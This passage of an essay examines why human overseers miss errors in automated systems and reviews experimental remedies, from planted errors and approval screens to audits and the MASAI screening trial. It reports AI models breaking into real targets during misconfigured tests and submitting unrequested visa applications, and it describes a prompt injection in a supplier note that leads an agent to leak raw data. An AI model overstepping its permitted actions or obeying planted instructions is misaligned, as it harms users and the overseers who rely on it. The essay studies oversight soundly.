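The sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is the best-known account of how an organisation can tolerate a warning sign for years. It examines the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986 after rubber seals failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. Engineers had first seen damage to a seal in 1981, after the shuttle programme's second flight, although the design allowed for none. They investigated and concluded that this much damage was tolerable, and the next flights returned safely. When they saw worse damage, they raised the limit. Vaughan called this change in what counted as normal the *normalisation of deviance*. The engineers followed procedure throughout and discussed the damage openly.

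This resembles learned carelessness across a whole organisation, in which people treat each safe return as a substitute for the check they skipped. The explanation should therefore suit systems that nearly always work, but it only partly fits the cases here.

Horizon best fits Vaughan's account of the normalisation of deviance, since support staff dealt with its faults one at a time, and running a system with a steady supply of known errors became routine. But the engineers Vaughan studied believed the risk was acceptable and wrote down why. "Normalisation" would be too kind a word for what an organisation does when it knows of errors and tells courts there are none. Robodebt fits less well because its central defect did not develop gradually. Officials had advice that the method was unlawful before they sent the first letter.

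The theory also requires that somebody notice a deviation and get used to it. The hospitals using the risk algorithm had apparently noticed nothing, and the same may be true of Anthropic's tests. Novaknown reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, one in May and 19 in August. If someone had seen the one in May and accepted it, that would be a small instance of normalisation, but there is no evidence that anyone did.

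### Latent conditions

In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the psychologist James Reason distinguished active failures, such as missing a warning, from *latent conditions*. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, managers and rule-makers build into a system long before an accident. They do no damage until they combine with each other or with somebody's mistake.

The break-ins by Anthropic's models during testing are almost a textbook example of delayed failure. Staff told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The tests also ran without the safeguards built into Anthropic's released models, which is standard for such work. These conditions did no harm until a model attacked a target that turned out to be real. The false tip arose in a similar way, from live internet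 access and a list of prohibitions that left out forms.

Robodebt caused harm without any such coincidence. A debt based on averaging could be wrong the first time anyone used the method, even if every official followed instructions. The health-risk algorithm also caused harm in routine operation. These defects were latent only in the sense that people had not seen them, or had not admitted to seeing them.

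Reason's idea is also easy to apply in hindsight. Post Office contracts, the courts' presumption about computers and Fujitsu's control of the records all look like latent conditions now, but every large organisation has arrangements that would look as bad if something went wrong. As with complacency, the label is useful only if someone can apply it before the outcome is known. An auditor in 2000 could have asked how a subpostmaster would prove Horizon wrong, and found hardly any way to do so.

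That question applies to more of these cases than either theory does. Horizon's victims could complain but could not see the data. People who challenged their Robodebt debts sometimes won, but each win settled only that person's case. Most patients whom the risk algorithm passed over would never have known they had a score, so they could not complain about it. In each case, the people with a reason to look for errors saw one decision at a time, and the organisation that could compare thousands had no pressing reason to do so. The medical cases ended when researchers compared the records. Horizon and Robodebt ended only after court cases, although people inside the organisations already knew about the problems.

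## Tests of remedies

A remedy has to match the reason errors go unnoticed. Training an overseer to check more carefully may help if the evidence is in files she isn't reading, but it won't help if the evidence is in a database she can't open or if none will exist until a customer complains. Researchers have tested remedies for each of these problems, but mostly in sessions of a few hours or less. The main exception is a Swedish breast-screening trial that counted the cancers that appeared after screening.

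### Training on the automation's failures

The simplest training is a warning that the automation can fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether letting people experience failures works better. Engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. The experimenters warned all of them that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid also failed during an hour of training, raising no alarm for two of the ten faults, and the experimenters told these students how many faults they had detected.

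In the main session, the aid handled nine faults correctly and raised no alarm for the tenth. Eighty percent of the students who had received only the warning failed to notice the tenth fault in time, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced failures in training. Each group had only about ten students, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The difference had almost vanished by the aid's next missed alarm, three faults later, when the figures were 22 and 18 percent. The warned students seem to have learned as much from one real failure as the others had from training. The advantage of training is that people experience their first failure when nothing is at stake. This matters most with a very reliable system, because its first real failure may be the one that does serious harm.

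The students' learning was also narrow. For the last fault, the aid raised an alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74 percent of all the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Those who had experienced missed alarms opened more readings while the aid was silent, about 19 a minute compared with 14, but they did not check its diagnoses more thoroughly. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that found the opposite. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not monitor more closely when the aid was silent. An insurer that trains its overseers on wrong refusals should therefore not expect them to notice more of the claims the system wrongly pays.

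Training can reduce automation bias, although the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent it. In a study by Reichenbach and colleagues, an early automation failure made students check more and follow a wrong diagnosis less often, and they did not take significantly longer over each diagnosis. The researchers did not retest the students weeks later, so it is unclear how often the training would need repeating.

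### Taking the task back for a while

Another way to keep people watching is to have them do the automated task from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this in a flight simulation in which automation monitored the engines while participants did two other tasks. In the middle of the second of three 30-minute sessions, one group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes and then handed it back. In another group, only the people who had been monitoring poorly did so. In the control groups, the engine monitoring stayed automated throughout.

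All the groups detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then did ten minutes of manual work detected significantly more afterwards. The benefit lasted for the rest of the experiment, though that was only about 40 minutes. The manual work took ten minutes out of 90, and it could be skipped for people who were already monitoring well.

Avril, Cegarra and colleagues measured how long people looked at an automated task over 90 minutes. Without periods of manual control, participants looked less and less at automation that worked perfectly, and more and more at automation that never worked. Planned manual periods greatly reduced both changes. This result is mixed because people should look more at automation that never works.

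In the claims office, the overseer could decide 20 claims a day herself before seeing the system's decisions. This would take more than three hours at ten minutes a claim. But it would keep her in practice, and her disagreements with the system would provide an estimate of its error rate that did not depend on how carefully she reviewed its work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI, mainly to preserve skill. The flight simulation is only indirect evidence for this, since watching a gauge takes much less judgement than deciding a claim.

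### Planted errors

Airport X-ray software can insert an image of a weapon into the scan of a real bag. The software records whether the screener spotted the weapon, and she learns soon afterwards that it was a test. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an AI agent's work in the same way, so that a missed error can prompt a break, a change of task or retraining, but they do not report a trial. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers shows that planted errors can measure inattention, but it did not test whether they reduce it.

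Planting errors should weaken the low-prevalence effect, because it makes errors more common. If the system gets one decision in 500 wrong and the office plants an error in one file in 100, the overseer encounters six times as many errors as before.

Planted errors can also help determine what an override rate means. In the earlier example, eight overturned decisions in 1,000 could mean that the overseer had caught 80 percent of the errors or only 16 percent. If the office plants 50 errors, she should catch about 40 in the first case and about eight in the second.

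This assumes that planted errors are as easy to find as real ones. The office can plant only the kinds of error it already knows about, and overseers may learn to recognise them. Bahner and colleagues' results suggest that practice on one kind of error may not make people more alert to others. The office must also make sure no planted refusal reaches a customer.

### Monitoring the overseer's attention

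Carmakers use steering sensors and cameras to detect inattentive drivers and remind them to watch the road. As described earlier, drivers can satisfy some of these systems by nudging the wheel or glancing briefly at the road. But the month-long studies had no comparison group without reminders, and drivers in such a group might have been even more distracted. Adding up the time a driver looks away over several minutes would at least prevent a quick glance from resetting the count.

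Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether people who review an agent's work spend less time on each review while approving at the same rate, and whether they take longer over more complex work. Review time may also fall because the reviewer has become more skilled, so a fall is a reason to investigate, not proof of complacency. A reviewer who knows that her manager tracks review time can also game the measure by leaving each file open longer without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this risk and warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use for other purposes.

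### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Designers can make people think before they accept an AI's answer, for example by requiring them to record their own answer first, making them wait for the AI's, or asking what evidence would change their minds. Researchers call these devices *cognitive forcing functions*.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs in an experiment with 199 people. Participants followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when the AI gave its answer with an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A company that chooses software by user satisfaction would therefore tend to reject the most effective designs.

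Wrong advice can still mislead people who record their own answer first. It led the tissue-sample experts and West Point cadets described earlier to change some correct answers. Those experiments had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so they do not show how much recording an answer helped. The method also uses up much of the time that automation saves, because the person has to do the whole task. It makes more sense for a few consequential decisions than for 1,000 claims a day.

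### Explanations and confidence scores

Explanations can help overseers find mistakes, but they can also make wrong answers more convincing. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) cites this work and later research to argue that explanations can increase overreliance unless they make answers easier to verify. It also cites an interface that helped people find errors faster in records of agents' work, but left them more confident when they were wrong.

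In the break-even formula, a useful explanation lowers *c*, the cost of a check. If a system concludes that a customer's cover lapsed in March from a page that only records a change of address, a link to that page lets the overseer see the mistake at once. If the system only states its conclusion, she still has to search the file.

The overseer could use confidence scores to choose which files to read, but only if the scores track accuracy. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' stated confidence correlated at only 0.07 with whether they were right. A score based on the system's past errors might work better. If half of all errors fell in the riskiest tenth of files, the overseer would find five times as many errors per hour there as in a random selection. She would still need to read some of the remaining files, because they would contain the other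 half of the errors.

### What an approval request shows

Approval requests usually show only the agent's next step, which may not be enough to judge it. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, and it then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary. The evidence that something is wrong is several steps back, so the request doesn't show it.

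Eighty volunteers each used one of four approval screens to judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's rules. The most elaborate screen had the same facts as a full log but arranged them around what approving would do. In the auditor example, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approving would send it to the auditor.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
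|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0 percent | 91.7 percent | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3 percent | 90.0 percent | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's rules and a full log | 32.5 percent | 87.5 percent | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2 percent | 85.8 percent | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it by consequence saved about five seconds and may have prevented some further mistakes, but after adjustment the effect could plausibly be anything from a 20-point reduction in unsafe approvals to a 4-point increase. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved seven of 30 requests with either screen.

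The better screens also have drawbacks. Suppose one request in 1,000 is unsafe and people behave as they did in the experiment. For each unsafe action prevented, switching from the short description to the consequence screen would add about 15 hours of reviewing and cause reviewers to wrongly refuse about 190 more safe requests. The switch would be worthwhile if the unsafe action would expose a customer database, but not if it would send a badly formatted email. If unsafe requests were that rare, reviewers would probably also catch a smaller share of them.

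An organisation can also send people fewer requests. Mitchell and colleagues recommend setting limits within which an agent may act freely, and letting people review a completed unit of work as a batch. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, which is a reason to expect fewer requests to help. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers made only 12 decisions each, too few to test this. A direct test would vary the number of routine requests while keeping the dangerous ones the same.

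Batching has a drawback too, because the agent acts before anyone reviews its work. It suits edits to a draft, which a reviewer can undo, but not payments.

### An automated second check

Automated checks do not get tired, and Anthropic's automated check stopped far more of the dangerous commands in its experiment than the testers did. Hossain and colleagues tested a different kind of check, which records an agent's actions and traces the sources of the files it makes, without relying on the agent's own account. It detected 89.2 percent of 120 violations. When it could block actions, it reduced the rate of unsafe effects from 43.3 to 5.0 percent for one agent, but interfered slightly with legitimate work.

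An automated check can shift complacency to whoever oversees it. If the check is nearly always right, that person has as little reason to look closely as the original overseer had. But the check is easier to test than a person. The office can run thousands of known errors through it overnight and repeat the test after each update. Like planted errors, these tests cover only the kinds of mistake that somebody has thought of.

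The second objection is that the check may have the same blind spots as the system it checks. If two checks each miss 10 percent of errors and fail independently, 1 percent of errors get past both. Reliability engineers allow for shared causes with the *beta factor*, the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. With a beta factor of 30 percent, about 3.5 percent of errors get past both checks.

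Errors by different AI models often seem to have shared causes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites a finding that the votes of nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent votes. In the standard formula, *n* votes with an average correlation of *r* are equivalent to *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent votes, so this result implies a correlation of about 0.44. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as their capability rises, and that AI judges favour models that resemble them. Progress could therefore make each model more accurate but a second model's opinion less informative.

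Presentation can mislead AI judges, as it can people. In one setting described in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, elaborately written wrong answers raised the judges' rate of confident errors from 1.5 to 7.9 percent.

A second check helps most when it uses different information or has a different task. A second model that reads the same claim file will probably accept the same false gap in cover, but a simple program that compares the file with the customer's premium payments could expose it. Giving the second model a broader instruction can also help, as it did in the radiology experiment described earlier.

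### How many cases to audit

None of these remedies finds an error that looks correct to everyone who sees it at the time. An organisation can look for such errors later by having someone decide a random sample of past cases afresh. By the calculation behind the rule of three, a sample of *n* cases has at least a 95 percent chance of including an error if (1 − *p*)ⁿ is no more than 0.05, where *p* is the error rate.

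If a system's error rate is 0.5 percent and reviewers recognise every error, an audit needs 598 cases to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If reviewers recognise only 60 percent of errors, they find errors in 0.3 percent of cases, and the audit needs 998 cases.

The claims office has a lower error rate, one in 500, so it needs to check 1,497 files, or 2,495 if reviewers spot only 60 percent of errors. At two minutes a file, that takes 50 or 83 hours. Finding one error may be enough to reveal a shared cause such as the address fault, but measuring the error rate takes a larger audit. If reviewers who recognised every error found three in 1,497 files, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.04 and 0.6 percent.

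A random sample can also contain too few of the cases that matter most. If one claim in 100 concerns urgent treatment, a sample of 598 files will include about six urgent ones. The office needs 59 urgent files to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error when 5 percent of urgent claims are wrong, so it should sample them separately.

Checking a larger sample of files does not help if the files don't contain the evidence. Reviewers then have to collect new evidence, for example by calling the customer or asking the bank for payment records. To check an AI agent, they may have to read the record of its work as well as its output, as in the fruit-fly task that Passi and Singh describe. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations using agents require access to the records of an incident and an independent review, neither of which the subpostmasters accused on the basis of Horizon's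 figures had.

### Following patients after screening

Even a perfect audit of past decisions may not show whether outcomes were better or worse than they would have been without the AI system. To find out, researchers need a comparison group and enough time for any harm to appear, both of which the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening had.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

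According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, early results showed that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44.2 percent. But finding more cancers does not prove that the radiologists missed fewer dangerous ones, because some cancers found by screening would never have caused symptoms.

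The trial's main measure was therefore *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if there is no next screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The researchers had decided to accept at most 20 percent more interval cancers with AI support. The confidence interval ran from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, so AI-supported screening met the standard, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers.

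AI-supported screening also had higher sensitivity, finding 80.5 percent of the known cancers compared with 73.8 percent, and raised no more false alarms. Most of the gain in sensitivity came from the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women found at screening, since interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have appeared only after the follow-up ended, or never, so the interval-cancer rate is the more cautious measure of what screening missed.

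MASAI is the best evidence in this field that AI support can work well in routine use, even with fewer people checking. It does not show that the radiologists avoided automation bias. Low AI scores may have led them to overlook some cancers, as happened with readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment. If so, the cancers that AI support helped them find made up for those they missed.

The software changes while researchers wait for outcomes. The last women joined MASAI in December 2022, and the results appeared in January 2026. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the version that MASAI used with a newer one on past examinations. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 percent. For interval cancers, the figure was about 45 percent with both versions. A hospital that tested the update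 only on cancers its radiologists had found would have seen a clear improvement without learning that the update was no better at flagging the cancers they had missed.

The claims office could run a similar trial by sending a random tenth of its claims to clerks and comparing wrong refusals in the two groups a year later. To find those refusals, it would have to contact a random sample of refused customers from each group instead of relying on appeals. Missed cases were easier to find in Sweden's screening programme, because a woman with a growing cancer usually ends up seeing a doctor whether or not she suspects that screening missed it.

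### Article 14 and the case against requiring oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system, which the article calls automation bias.

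These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for many systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amendment. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was partly meant to give companies access to the necessary technical standards first.

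Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, most students who received only a warning still overlooked the aid's first missed alarm. An organisation that met Article 14 with only a warning in its training manual would be relying on the least effective remedy in that experiment.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues more broadly that people cannot do what oversight policies expect of them, and that requiring oversight can therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer concerns about an unreliable algorithm by pointing to the official who approves each decision, and can blame that official when something goes wrong. Passi and Singh similarly warn that users of AI agents may become "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for failures they had little power to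 prevent.

One reply is that agencies would keep using the systems even without a requirement for human oversight. An overseer with the authority to stop a system is useful against visible failures, even if she misses most silent ones. Another reply is that people oversee badly because they get so little support. Mitchell and colleagues argue for better tools, breaks, rotation between tasks and an end to productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. As they note, most organisations have not tried these measures together, so there is little evidence on how well the combination would work.

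Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that it is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The agency could get some of that evidence by planting errors and measuring how many the overseers catch. If they caught 14 percent, about the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, the agency could not credibly present its overseers as the main protection against the system's mistakes. If they caught 90 percent, Green's objection would be much weaker for the kinds of errors planted, but the agency would still need audits and follow-up to find errors that leave no trace in the file.
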